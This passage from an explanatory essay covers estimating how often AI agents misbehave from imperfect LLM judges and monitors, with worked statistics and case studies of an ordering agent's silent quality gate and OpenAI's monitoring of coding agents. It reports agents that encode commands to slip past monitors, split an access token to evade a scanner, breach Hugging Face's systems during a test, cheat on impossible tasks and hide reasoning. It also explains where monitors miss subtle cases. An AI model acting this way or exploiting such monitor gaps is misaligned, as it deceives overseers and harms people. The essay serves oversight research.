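Physicists make the same distinction. Zhu, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Unfolding for Cross Section Measurements*, explain that OmniFold allows the true distribution to differ from the simulated one, but gives a biased result if the simulated detector responds differently from the real one. Physicists usually repeat the unfolding with several alternative detector models, which takes a lot of computing. Zhu and colleagues instead estimate the true distribution together with the uncertain part of the response, such as how much the detector blurs jet energies.

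A physics experiment at least uses one detector for all its data. Developers often calibrate a judge on some agents and then use it on others. Ameur and colleagues show how far off the corrected rate will be, even with unlimited data. If r is the new agent's true rate, s and f are the error rates from the calibration set, and s* and f* are the judge's actual error rates on the new agent, the bias is

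[r(s* − s) + (1 − r)(f* − f)] / (s − f)

This happens when the judge is less accurate on some kinds of session than others and the agents produce those kinds in different proportions, even if the judge has no information about which agent it is judging. The first section's example of insecure code and specification gaming works the same way.

Ameur and colleagues cite, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent sessions with expert labels. The judges had to recognise when an agent had succeeded. One judge's sensitivity fell from 84% on the shortest third of sessions to 18% on the longest third. For judges based on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, it fell from about 88% to 36% and 48% respectively. Newer models may handle long sessions better. The drop may also be due to task difficulty rather than length, since long sessions probably involve harder tasks.

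Suppose half the successes used to calibrate the first judge are short and half are long, so that its average sensitivity is 51%. If an agent's successes are all long, the corrected estimate would count only about a third of them, even if the judge never accepts a failure. Taking the majority verdict from several tries could make this error worse. With three independent tries, the judge's sensitivity would rise to 93% on short sessions but fall to 9% on long ones.

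The researchers tested the correction on four partly simulated agents. Even when the judge's average error rates were known exactly, the corrected estimates were off by up to 25 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. Random audits kept the average error for every agent below 0.3 percentage points. Because the researchers designed the benchmark to make the judge's errors depend on the session, it shows that the problem can be severe, but not how often it is.

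The researchers tried estimating separate error rates for 48 kinds of session, defined by length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 labels, only 21% of the new agent's sessions were of a kind with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 4,800 labels, this rose to 80%, but the average error was still 7.7 points. Auditing a random 12% of the new agent's sessions gave an error of about 2 points.

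If nobody can audit the new agent, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a range for its success rate. In their example, the calibration set covers 80% of the agent's sessions, and the successes among those make up 44.5% of all sessions. The other 20% could be all failures or all successes, so the true success rate is between 44.5% and 64.5%. It was actually 52.5%, while extrapolating from short sessions gave 43.1%, which is below the range.

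Ranges like this are much less useful for rare misbehaviour. If 0.1% of sessions are known to be bad and 20% are of an unfamiliar kind, the range is 0.1% to 20.1%. The investigator then needs to audit the unfamiliar sessions, or have good outside evidence about them.

Several judges can sometimes replace human labels. If three judges make independent errors and each does better than chance, their pattern of agreement is enough to estimate the true rate and each judge's error rates. But judges tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are based on the same model. In one simulation, the average error of this method rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points as the judges' errors became more correlated. With a 10% human audit, the average error stayed below 1 point.

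### Errors in the human labels

All four methods for correcting judges' verdicts assume that the human labels contain no errors. This is a serious problem when misbehaviour is rare, because a few wrong labels can outnumber the real cases.

Suppose reviewers read 10,000 random sessions from the opening example, of which 10 are bad. They catch 9 of the 10 but also wrongly call 50 (0.5%) of the harmless sessions bad. If their mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's, the monitor flags about 8 of these 59 "bad" sessions, so its measured sensitivity is 13% instead of 80%. The corrected estimate is then 0.59%, the same as the share of sessions the reviewers called bad. It is nearly six times the true rate because the correction has reproduced the reviewers' errors.

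Reviewers' mistakes can also make the monitor look better than it is. If an agent's false report of success fools both the reviewer and the monitor, the reviewer labels the session harmless, so it never counts as a miss. If the reviewers overlooked exactly the same bad sessions as the monitor, the monitor's measured sensitivity would be 100%.

Correcting wrong accusations takes fairly little work, because a second team only has to reread the 59 sessions that the reviewers called bad. Finding the bad sessions that the reviewers missed would mean rereading the other 9,941. Staged misbehaviour avoids this rereading, because whoever stages it already knows which sessions are bad, but the monitor may be better or worse at catching staged cases than real ones.

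Feng and colleagues suggest that when reviewers disagree, future methods treat the true label as unknown and estimate it along with the error rates. This could account for careless or inconsistent labelling, but not for reviewers defining misbehaviour differently.

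## An ordering agent whose quality check flagged nothing

No correction can recover a true rate from a detector that responds to bad cases exactly as it does to good ones. The quality check built into Lumivate's AI agent for taking food and drink orders seems to have been such a detector. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Lumivate researchers Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe how they test the agent's components. In a companion study, they compared the quality check with human reviews of the transcripts.

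In the quality check, an LLM judge scores each conversation and can note possible faults, and an automatic gate then passes or fails it. In a batch of 100 test conversations, human review confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the gate failed none of the conversations. In an earlier batch, the check had caught two of nine recurring problems, or 22% (95% interval 6.3% to 54.7%).

Each of the nine problems is a pattern that may appear in many conversations, while the 23 defects could be spread over many conversations or concentrated in a few. So the study doesn't show that 23% of conversations were bad, or that the gate would catch 22% of bad conversations.

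### Why the gate stayed silent

The judge scored conversations on how well the agent understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's voice and personalised its replies. It caught faults visible in a single reply, such as a made-up statistic or the wrong language, but tended to miss faults that only appear when a reader compares several turns, such as the agent claiming to have added an item that isn't in the cart.

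Yet the judge often described such faults in its notes. In a set of 220 conversations, it left notes on 125, and 114 of those described a problem with the cart or with the step where the customer confirms the order. The judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice because none of its three categories fitted. A low score would have made no difference, because the gate failed a conversation only if the agent hung or broke a hard-coded rule, whatever the scores were.

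*RealMath-Eval* (2026) found a milder version of this problem when LLM judges marked students' mathematics. In two of the cases it examines, the judge named the student's key error but still gave too high a score.

The Lumivate researchers conclude that their judge detected most of the defects and that the rest of the system discarded its observations. The claim about discarding is well supported, but it is less certain that the judge detected most of the defects, because the researchers counted the notes from the logs without checking them against human labels.

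Their other data suggest that many of the notes were false alarms. Two people separately read a sample of 80 test conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9. They both flagged 8 of the same conversations, so together they flagged 16, or 20% of the sample. At that rate, 44 of the 220 conversations would be defective. Even if the judge left a note on all 44, its other 81 notes were on the 176 sound conversations, a false-alarm rate of 46%. This assumes that the sample was typical and that the two readers together missed few defects.

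A judge can also flag a bad case for the wrong reason. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges to spot answers that cited an internet standard after a newer one had replaced it. One model in their pilot flagged almost every old citation, even when the question was about a date before the replacement existed. That model would score very well on a test containing only real faults. The researchers therefore included correct answers that looked like the faulty ones, and counted a catch only if the judge gave the right reason.

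### Correcting a rate of zero

With no flags, the apparent rate p is zero, so the Rogan-Gladen formula, (p − f) / (s − f), reduces to

r = −f / (s − f)

If the sensitivity s is greater than the false-alarm rate f, this is zero when f is zero and negative otherwise. Both results are wrong because the batch has 23 confirmed defects.

The Lumivate researchers say that a gate reporting 0% can't limit the true rate without independent human data. This is true when nobody knows the gate's sensitivity. But if earlier human labels had shown that a gate catches 20% of bad conversations, no flags in 100 conversations would mean a flag rate below about 3%, by the rule of three, and so a true rate below about 15%.

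The 22% from the earlier batch can't be used here. If the gate had an independent 22% chance of catching each defect, it would miss all 23 only about 0.3% of the time. At 6.3%, the bottom of the interval, it would miss them all about 22% of the time, so the two batches don't strictly contradict each other. But a gate that doesn't use the judge's scores can't flag a cart error that breaks no hard-coded rule. For such defects, s and f are both zero, so the formula divides zero by zero.

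Zhang and colleagues deal with missing information more sensibly in their tests of the agent's components, where a component that no test covers gets a result of "null" instead of 100%. Four of the 23 groups of tests were empty, including the one for the agent's memory. A gate whose sensitivity is unknown could also return "null" for its failure rate.

### Identical columns in the response matrix

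IBU can't recover the missing information either. Each pass multiplies the current estimate for true category j by a factor m_j:

t_j(new) = t_j m_j, where m_j = (1/ε_j) Σ_i [ d_i R_ij / Σ_k R_ik t_k ]

Suppose that categories a and b have identical columns in the response matrix. The proof that IBU can't separate them takes two lines:

1. R_ia = R_ib for every output i, so ε_a = ε_b and therefore m_a = m_b.
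2. t_a(new) / t_b(new) = (t_a m_a) / (t_b m_b) = t_a / t_b.

The ratio of a to b therefore stays at its prior value, no matter how many passes the analyst runs or how much data there is.

For the silent gate, a and b are defective and sound conversations. Leaving aside hangs and broken rules, the gate fails 0% of both and passes 100% of both. The results for the batch of 100 are:

| Prior share of defective conversations | Estimated number after 1 pass | After 1,000 passes | Predicted gate failures |
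|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Every row passes the refolding check and successive passes agree exactly, so only a comparison of different priors reveals the problem.

The result would be very different if the gate flagged 20% of defective conversations and no sound ones. With no flags, each pass would multiply the ratio of defective to sound conversations by 0.8. An initial estimate of 50 defective conversations would fall to 44 after one pass and about 1 after 20. An analyst who wrongly assumed this sensitivity for the Lumivate gate would conclude that the batch had almost no defects.

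Identical columns are less of a problem when both categories are misbehaviour. If a monitor reacts the same way to deleted files and leaked passwords, unfolding can't estimate how many sessions had each, but it may still estimate the total. The ordering agent's defective conversations have the same column as its sound ones, and the total of those two doesn't show how many were defective.

Information can also be lost when no two columns are identical. Suppose a yes-or-no monitor flags 1% of harmless sessions, 41% of minor cases and 81% of serious ones. Twenty minor cases then produce as many flags on average as ten harmless sessions and ten serious cases. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that the outputs determine the true mix in every case only if the columns are linearly independent, meaning no column is a weighted sum of the others.

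Volobouev (2014) points out in *On the Expectation-Maximization Unfolding with Smoothing* that more data doesn't help when this condition fails. If the columns are merely very similar, as they are for the monitor whose severity labels are right only 55% of the time, more data does help, but the analyst may need a lot of it.

### If the gate had flagged 10%

The Lumivate researchers also calculated what a 10% failure rate would mean if the gate were not silent. They took sensitivities from 18% to 22%, based on the share of patterns the check had caught, and assumed three false-alarm rates. The true defect rates from the Rogan-Gladen formula are:

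| Assumed false-alarm rate | Sensitivity 18% | Sensitivity 20% | Sensitivity 22% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 50% | 45% |
| 1% | 53% | 47% | 43% |
| 5% | 38% | 33% | 29% |

So the true rate would be three to six times the apparent rate. The researchers call this estimate illustrative because they hadn't measured the false-alarm rate and because the formula requires the sensitivity for single turns or conversations, not for patterns.

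Both problems could change the answer a lot. With a sensitivity of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 9%, the true rate would be 9%, slightly below the apparent rate. The researchers say that any nonzero rate from a gate with low sensitivity is an undercount, but here that is true only if the false-alarm rate is below 8.9%. The existing gate probably meets this condition, since it failed none of the 220 conversations, but a new gate that acted on the judge's notes might not.

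Using the sensitivity for patterns instead of conversations could bias the result in either direction. If a pattern appears in five conversations and counts as caught when the check flags any one of them, a 20% chance of catching the pattern means about a 4% chance per conversation. But the two patterns the check caught might also be the most common ones. If they caused half of all defective conversations and the check flagged every one of those, its sensitivity would be 50% and the true rate would be 20%.

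The range of 18% to 22% is also much narrower than the evidence allows. Assuming no false alarms, a 10% flag rate could mean that anywhere from 18% to 100% of the conversations were defective, given the full interval for a catch rate estimated from two catches out of nine.

It is also unclear how far the study applies to other products, or even to this agent's real customers. The researchers studied their own company's agent in one bilingual deployment, and the study was a preprint when *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* described it. The count of 23 defects depends mainly on one analyst's judgement. The test conversations deliberately included many difficult requests, such as complicated diets and cancelled orders, which tend to cause the faults the gate misses. The researchers expect the gate to catch a larger share of defects in ordinary traffic. These limits make the 22% a poor guide to other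 judges, but they don't affect the proof about identical columns.

### Measurements that would separate the columns

The cheapest new measurement would be to have people label conversations whose judge notes are already in the logs. The analyst could then split the gate's "pass" into "pass with a note" and "pass without a note". If notes are more common on defective conversations than on sound ones, the columns are no longer identical. *Counsel* (2026) contains similar labels, which record people's verdicts on LLM judges' criticisms of customer-support and coding agents. One possible verdict is "Should not have flagged".

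These labels might show that the notes are not very useful for counting. Suppose the judge writes notes on 90% of defective conversations and 50% of sound ones. We would estimate from the 125 notes that 17% of the 220 conversations were defective, but with error rates estimated from 200 random labelled conversations, the standard error would be about 12 percentage points. Counting the defects in those 200 would give a standard error below 3 points.

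The Lumivate researchers propose new scoring categories for guardrails, recovery from mistakes, safety and keeping track of the order, and want serious faults in these categories to fail the conversation. The new categories would give the judge a place to record the problems it detects. However, a gate that acted on every existing note would fail 57% of conversations. The researchers predict that new categories alone would uncover few additional faults that span several turns, but haven't tested this.

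They also suggest showing the judge how the cart and other stored information change between turns. Some of these checks don't need a judge. If the agent says it has added a coffee, a simple program can check whether the cart contains one.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested a similar check on airline and retail agents with simulated customers. The check compared whether a task should change the database with whether the agent had changed it. Two people labelled 120 conversations without seeing the results of any automatic check. They found 11 forbidden changes, such as cancelling a booking when the airline's policy didn't allow it, and 55 fully correct conversations.

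| Check | Forbidden changes flagged (of 11) | Correct conversations flagged (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, given the policy | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the policy | 11 | 40 |
| Database check | 11 | 2 |

GPT-4.1-mini also flagged nothing on these conversations. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the policy more than doubled its catches but also raised its false-alarm rate from 20% to 73%. The gap between sensitivity and false-alarm rate barely changed, from 25 to 27 percentage points, and this gap determines how much the Rogan-Gladen formula magnifies noise. For the database check, the gap was 96 points.

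The database check's score of 11 out of 11 makes it look better than it is, because a change only counted as forbidden if it altered the database in a way the task didn't call for. The labellers found 53 conversations in which the agent changed the database when it shouldn't have, didn't change it when it should have, or made the wrong change. The check caught only 24 of them. In most of the others, the agent made a change that the task required, but at the wrong time or with the wrong content. A program that only checks whether the cart contains a coffee would likewise miss a coffee with the wrong milk.

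The stored information has to be accurate too. Shah and colleagues gave judges a record of which standards were still current, but had deleted some replacements from it, which left outdated standards listed as current. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations when it saw only the documents, but one of 24 when it also saw the incorrect record. An ordering agent's judge could make the same mistake if it relied on an incorrect cart record.

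## OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents

Lumivate's gate reported no failures in 100 conversations, few enough for people to read. In March 2026, OpenAI also reported a count of zero, from tens of millions of sessions. Its employees use AI agents to write and run code, and another model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, checks the sessions for misbehaviour. This monitor has access to everything the agent saw and did, including its chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a task before acting. The monitor grades what it finds by severity, and human reviewers receive the more severe cases within 30 minutes.

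The monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate testing, and none of the highest severity. Among other things, it caught agents encoding commands to get past monitors and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI said it had not yet detected any real sabotage or scheming, but could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses on real traffic.

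By September 2026 the severity scale ran from 0 to 4. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), level 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Level 4 applies when the behaviour seems to be part of a broader misaligned plan. The same deletion could therefore be level 3 or level 4, depending on why the agent did it.

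### What zero alerts can show

Suppose the monitor read 10 million sessions, a cautious interpretation of "tens of millions". Even if all 1,000 moderate alerts were false, the false-alarm rate at the moderate level would be only about 1 in 10,000. The false-alarm rate was the main unknown in the Santa Clara survey, but here the alert count shows that it must be low. The count doesn't limit the share of real cases that the monitor could be missing.

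For the highest level, the rule of three says that zero alerts in 10 million independent sessions mean an alert rate below about 3 in 10 million. Dividing this by the monitor's sensitivity to such cases gives a limit on the true rate:

| Sensitivity to the most severe cases | Upper limit on the true rate, per million | Upper limit on cases in 10 million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 | 3 |
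| 50% | 0.6 | 6 |
| 10% | 3 | 30 |
| 1% | 30 | 300 |
| 0% | None | None |

This is stronger evidence than Lumivate's zero. Even if the monitor caught only one case in a hundred, the upper limit on the most severe misbehaviour would be about 300 sessions in 10 million. But the monitor's sensitivity may differ greatly between kinds of case. If it catches 90% of clumsy plots and 0.1% of well-hidden ones, the upper limit is about 3 sessions for the clumsy plots and 3,000 for the hidden ones.

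The limit is also weaker if many sessions repeat the same task. Suppose the 10 million sessions came from 100,000 different tasks, and all sessions on the same task turned out the same way. The limit would then be 3 in 100,000, which is 100 times weaker. A sensitivity of 1% would weaken it by the same amount.

OpenAI can estimate the monitor's sensitivity to level 4 only from staged cases because, according to the system card, the level has only come up as a false positive or in synthetic tests of the monitor. If the monitor caught 50 out of 50 staged cases, its sensitivity to cases like those would probably be above 94%. Real plots could be harder to catch, particularly if the people who stage the cases think of the same warning signs as the people who write the monitor's instructions.

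Replaying real incidents avoids some of this problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one session, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access token, a kind of password, in the model's code. The model split the token into two pieces and rejoined them when the code ran, so the whole token no longer appeared in the code. A check on individual actions can miss this because each piece looks harmless.

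OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole session. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses low-severity. This is good evidence that the monitor improved on known problems, but weaker evidence about its sensitivity in general, because somebody had already noticed every incident in the set. The model also didn't always repeat its original misbehaviour in the replays.

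### Sessions and alerts that fall through

The monitor covered 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from custom or local setups. For every 10 million monitored sessions, about 10,000 went unmonitored, and the count of zero severe cases excludes them. If 1% of them contained severe misbehaviour, there would be 100 cases, far more than the limit of 3 for the monitored sessions if the monitor detects every case. There is no particular reason to expect so many, but the unmonitored sessions are not a random sample, so the rate in monitored sessions may not apply to them.

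The coverage figure also depends on which sessions count as coding traffic. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* explains that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on employees' use of coding agents rather than research workloads. A monitor can cover nearly all coding sessions and still have a detection efficiency close to zero for misbehaviour during tests and training.

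OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to training and evaluations. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI already knew what the agents had done when it made this assessment. In its reviews of past runs, it had also used hindsight to get better at recognising this type of behaviour. A high catch rate on the Hugging Face sessions is therefore a poor estimate of the catch rate on the next unfamiliar incident.

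An alert is also of little use if nobody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs, and that a cybersecurity tool had sent it an alert on 27 June. An analyst who counts confirmed incidents instead of raw alerts has to include this step in the response matrix. If the monitor covers 99.9% of sessions, flags 80% of the bad ones, and reviewers correctly follow up 90% of those flags, the overall sensitivity is

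0.999 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

Under OpenAI's new rules, teams that receive one of the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This should raise the last factor, though it also makes each false alarm more disruptive. Counts of confirmed incidents from before and after the change therefore need different response matrices.

### Comparing the monitor with employees' reports

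OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported on their own, as well as cases they had not reported. This comparison resembles capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the size of an animal population. For example, they catch some of the fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If a tenth of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population.

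Let n₁ be the number of real cases the monitor caught, n₂ the number employees reported and m the number on both lists. If the two lists are independent, m/n₂ estimates the monitor's sensitivity. The estimated total is

N = n₁ n₂ / m

If the monitor caught 200 cases, employees reported 50 and 40 were on both lists, the monitor's sensitivity would be about 80% and the total about 250. According to OpenAI, the monitor also caught every case that employees reported. The overlap m therefore equals the employee count n₂, and the estimated total N equals the monitor's count n₁, which taken at face value means that the monitor missed nothing.

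The strength of this evidence depends first on the number of reports. If employees reported 20 cases, a monitor with a sensitivity of 86% would have about a 5% chance of catching them all. With five reports, a monitor with a sensitivity of only 55% would have the same chance.

A larger number of reports wouldn't fix the more serious problem, which is that the two lists probably aren't independent. Employees are most likely to notice the obvious cases, such as missing files or strange messages, and so is the monitor. In this invented example, the monitor catches every obvious case but only a tenth of the subtle ones:

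| | Obvious cases | Subtle cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Caught by the monitor | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Reported by employees | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| On both lists | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The estimated total is 190 × 40 / 40 = 190, but the true number is 1,000. The monitor's sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is actually 19%. The monitor has flagged everything employees reported, plus 150 other cases, just as OpenAI said of its own monitor.

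The size of the error follows from the formula. For each case, let a be the probability that the monitor catches it and e the probability that an employee reports it. The expected values of n₁ and n₂ are the true number T times the averages of a and e. The expected overlap is T times the average of the product ae, which equals the product of the two averages plus their covariance, cov(a, e). Substituting these gives

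N ≈ T / [1 + cov(a, e) / (ā ē)]

where ā and ē are the averages. If the cases that are easier for the monitor are also easier for employees, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. In the example, the denominator is about 5.3.

The estimate could instead be too high if employees mostly reported damage that was hard to see in the session record, because the overlap would then be small. False alarms on the monitor's list also inflate the estimate, because the formula counts every entry as a real case. For OpenAI's monitor, though, undercounting seems the bigger risk, since an agent that hides something from the user is likely to leave fewer signs for the monitor too.

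If the investigator estimates the obvious and subtle cases separately, the formula correctly gives 100 obvious cases but divides zero by zero for the subtle ones, so it can't estimate how many there are. To estimate those, the investigator needs a second list that includes some of them. A random audit could provide one, but it would have to be very large when misbehaviour is this rare.

### Unfolding three grades of severity

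An investigator who did have good estimates of the monitor's error rates could unfold its alerts. In this invented example, the monitor reads 1,000,000 sessions, of which 997,000 are harmless, 2,800 contain minor misbehaviour and 200 contain serious misbehaviour. Its response matrix is:

| Monitor's output | Truly harmless | Truly minor | Truly serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flag | 0.998 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
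| Flag: minor | 0.0019 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Flag: serious | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The expected number of minor flags is 0.0019 × 997,000 + 0.55 × 2,800 + 0.30 × 200, or about 3,494. The expected number of serious flags is about 320, of which about 80 come from serious sessions, 140 from minor ones and 100 from harmless ones. The remaining 996,186 sessions get no flag.

With a flat prior, IBU starts by assuming that two thirds of the sessions are bad. It does very badly at first:

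| Passes | Minor | Serious | Total share of bad sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 236,964 | 177,519 | 41.4% |
| 2 | 131,438 | 73,719 | 20.5% |
| 4 | 29,474 | 9,263 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 3,493 | 367 | 0.39% |
| 20 | 2,785 | 223 | 0.30% |
| Limit | 2,800 | 200 | 0.30% |

The error comes almost entirely from the unflagged sessions. The monitor does not flag 40% of minor cases and 30% of serious ones. If all three categories were equally common, about 41% of unflagged sessions would be bad, and the first pass applies that share to 996,186 sessions. Each of the next few passes roughly halves the estimated number of bad sessions, which is far too slow because the starting point is more than 200 times too high.

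An analyst who used the common default of four passes would report 46 times too many serious cases. The refolding check would easily catch this mistake, because the fourth estimate predicts about 20,800 minor flags but the monitor raised only 3,494.

A more realistic prior helps a lot. If the analyst assumes that 99% of sessions are harmless, 0.9% are minor and 0.1% are serious, four passes give 3,631 minor and 266 serious cases, or 0.39% in all. If the prior is too low, at 0.009% minor and 0.001% serious, four passes give only 438 minor and 121 serious cases, about a fifth of the true total. With the same data and number of passes, the three priors give totals that differ by up to a factor of about 70.

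Stopping early isn't necessary here, because inverting the matrix magnifies the noise only moderately. If all million sessions were harmless, the monitor would raise 1,900 minor and 100 serious flags. Replacing a harmless session with a minor one adds 0.5481 minor flags and 0.0499 serious ones on average. Replacing it with a serious one adds 0.2981 and 0.3999. If the monitor raises a minor flags and c serious ones, solving the two equations gives the number of serious sessions:

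S = [0.5481 (c − 100) − 0.0499 (a − 1,900)] / 0.2043

This comes to 200, with a standard error of about 50 from chance variation in the flags. Four passes from a flat prior would reduce that noise but add an error of about 9,000.

The formula's estimates are also sensitive to errors in the harmless column. Suppose the chance that a harmless session gets a serious flag doubles from 0.0001 to 0.0002 without the analyst knowing. The monitor then raises about 100 extra serious flags, and each one adds about 2.7 to S. The estimate rises from 200 serious sessions to 467, while the estimate for minor ones falls from 2,800 to 2,655. If the analyst instead assumes 0.0002 when the rate is still 0.0001, inversion gives −67 serious sessions and the IBU estimate approaches zero.

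To estimate this probability with a standard error of 0.00001, people would need to label about a million harmless sessions. Reading the 320 serious flags to find the 80 that are correct would take much less work. Dividing 80 by the sensitivity, 0.40, gives the true number, 200, with a standard error of about 20. This result no longer depends on the false-alarm rate, but it still depends on the sensitivity, which has to be estimated separately.

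### Measuring what a monitor can catch

OpenAI has developed tests that estimate a monitor's sensitivity on cases with known answers. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Monitorability depends on both the agent and the monitor. For example, an agent could explain its cheating clearly in French, but a monitor that didn't understand French would miss it. The test suite contains 13 evaluations in 24 environments, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

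The researchers combine the true-positive rate, which is the sensitivity s, and the true-negative rate, which is one minus the false-alarm rate f, into a single score:

g-mean² = s (1 − f)

A monitor that guessed at random would score 0.25. Unlike accuracy, the score doesn't change merely because one agent misbehaves more often than another, so it suits comparisons between agents. It is much less useful for unfolding, which requires s and f separately. A monitor with s = 90% and f = 10% scores 0.81, and so does one with s = 81% and f = 0. In the example with 3,000 bad sessions in a million, the first would raise 99,700 false alarms and the second none.

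In some tests, the outcome shows what the agent did. For example, the researchers give an agent a coding task whose requirements should be impossible to meet. If the code passes the task's checks anyway, the agent must have cheated. The share of cheating runs that the monitor flags is its sensitivity, and the share of honest runs that it flags is its false-alarm rate.

These labels are sometimes wrong. A supposedly impossible task may have an honest solution. In tests where the agent was secretly instructed to sabotage its work, the monitor often flagged agents that tried and failed. The original labels counted only successful sabotage, so these flags looked like false alarms. Guan and colleagues removed some of these cases as a temporary fix.

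Outside one set of tasks with broken tools, the only misses the researchers found in this group of tests seemed to come from wrong labels. Low scores in these tests mostly reflected false alarms, which the researchers think are less common on real traffic. The low alert rate that OpenAI reported in March is consistent with this view.

Another kind of test uses mathematics and physics problems that experts believe can be solved in only a few ways. If the agent gets the right answer, it almost certainly used one of these methods, and the monitor has to find it in the chain of thought. These tests measure only sensitivity, because an agent that gets a wrong answer may still have used a known method and made an arithmetic error. The researchers therefore set the true-negative rate to 1 by convention instead of measuring it.

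### When nobody can label a single case

The remaining tests change something in the prompt and check whether the monitor detects that the change influenced the agent. In an example from Guan and colleagues, adding a hint to a multiple-choice question raises the rate at which the agent picks the hinted answer from 25% to 85%. Nobody can tell which of the hinted answers the agent would have given anyway, so there are no labels for individual cases.

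The difference between the groups still gives a minimum. The hint raised the rate by 60 percentage points, so it caused at least 0.60 / 0.85, or 71%, of the hinted answers in the second group. The researchers divide the monitor's flag rate on those answers by this minimum share and cap the result at 1:

TPR_mc = min[1, Pr(flag | hint, hinted answer) / 0.71]

This can overstate the sensitivity. In the example, the agent follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses the rest of the time, so the hint caused 0.80 / 0.85, or 94%, of the hinted answers. A monitor that flagged 71% of the hinted answers would get a perfect score while catching at most three quarters of those the hint caused. The gap disappears if the agent never gives the hinted answer without the hint, so the researchers recommend open-ended questions over multiple choice.

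The false-alarm rate comes from two groups: runs without the hint, and runs with the hint in which the agent gave a different answer. The score uses the geometric mean of their true-negative rates, so good performance on the easier runs without a hint doesn't mask errors on the others. But if the hint nearly always works, the second group contains hardly any runs. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets the true-negative rate to 1 when a group is empty. The score can then still be calculated, but it provides no evidence about false alarms in that group.

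Random noise can also make a monitor look worse than it is. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) originally kept every question on which a hint seemed to have a positive effect. With 30 runs in each group, nearly half of the questions with no real effect would pass this filter by chance. The monitor then loses points for failing to find an influence that doesn't exist. In one test, this error caused an apparent fall in monitorability late in an agent's training.

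Keeping only questions with a large measured effect would create another bias, because effects that look large by chance are more likely to be kept. The researchers now use 18 of the 30 runs in each group to select questions and the other 12 to calculate the score. After this change, the late training stages in that test had too few usable questions for the researchers to report a score.

### Different models, different matrices

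A monitor's sensitivity also depends on how openly an agent reveals what influenced it. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) compared explicit and implicit nudges to an agent in three settings. The monitor's sensitivity was 46, 11 and 42 percentage points higher with explicit nudges, but the combined score rose by only 0.33, 0.01 and 0.34 because the harmless cases in the explicit version were also harder to classify. In the second setting, extra false alarms cancelled out nearly all of the gain.

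Differences between agents often come from sensitivity instead. In one test in *Value Leakage* (2026), the monitor's true-negative rate was at or near 1 for every agent, so its scores differed mostly because it caught a larger share of some agents' cases than of others'. But "near 1" isn't precise enough for rare misbehaviour, because the three-grade example depends on a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000.

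The response matrix can change even when the agent's name stays the same. Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor, so an employee who turns down an agent's reasoning effort may also lower the monitor's sensitivity. During the training of two OpenAI models, monitorability rose at first and then mostly held steady, though it fell noticeably for one of them partway through. When the researchers rewarded a smaller model for hiding three topics in its chain of thought, its monitorability score fell in only one of 13 evaluations, a change that an average over all 13 could easily hide.

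Not all newer models are as easy to monitor as those in that study. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The loss of monitorability probably differs between columns of the response matrix. OpenAI expects that a monitor could recognise many highly destructive acts from the agent's actions alone. Deliberately poor work on safety research is harder to recognise, because without the chain of thought it can look like an honest mistake. A model that is aware of monitoring may also change its behaviour or its written reasoning, which would alter the response matrix.

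An investigator should therefore estimate sensitivity again for each new model, using enough staged cases to detect a change. Suppose a monitor's sensitivity falls from 80% on one model to 70% on the next. With 100 cases per model, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so the investigator would often miss the drop. About 290 cases per model would give an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

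## Public reports of AI incidents

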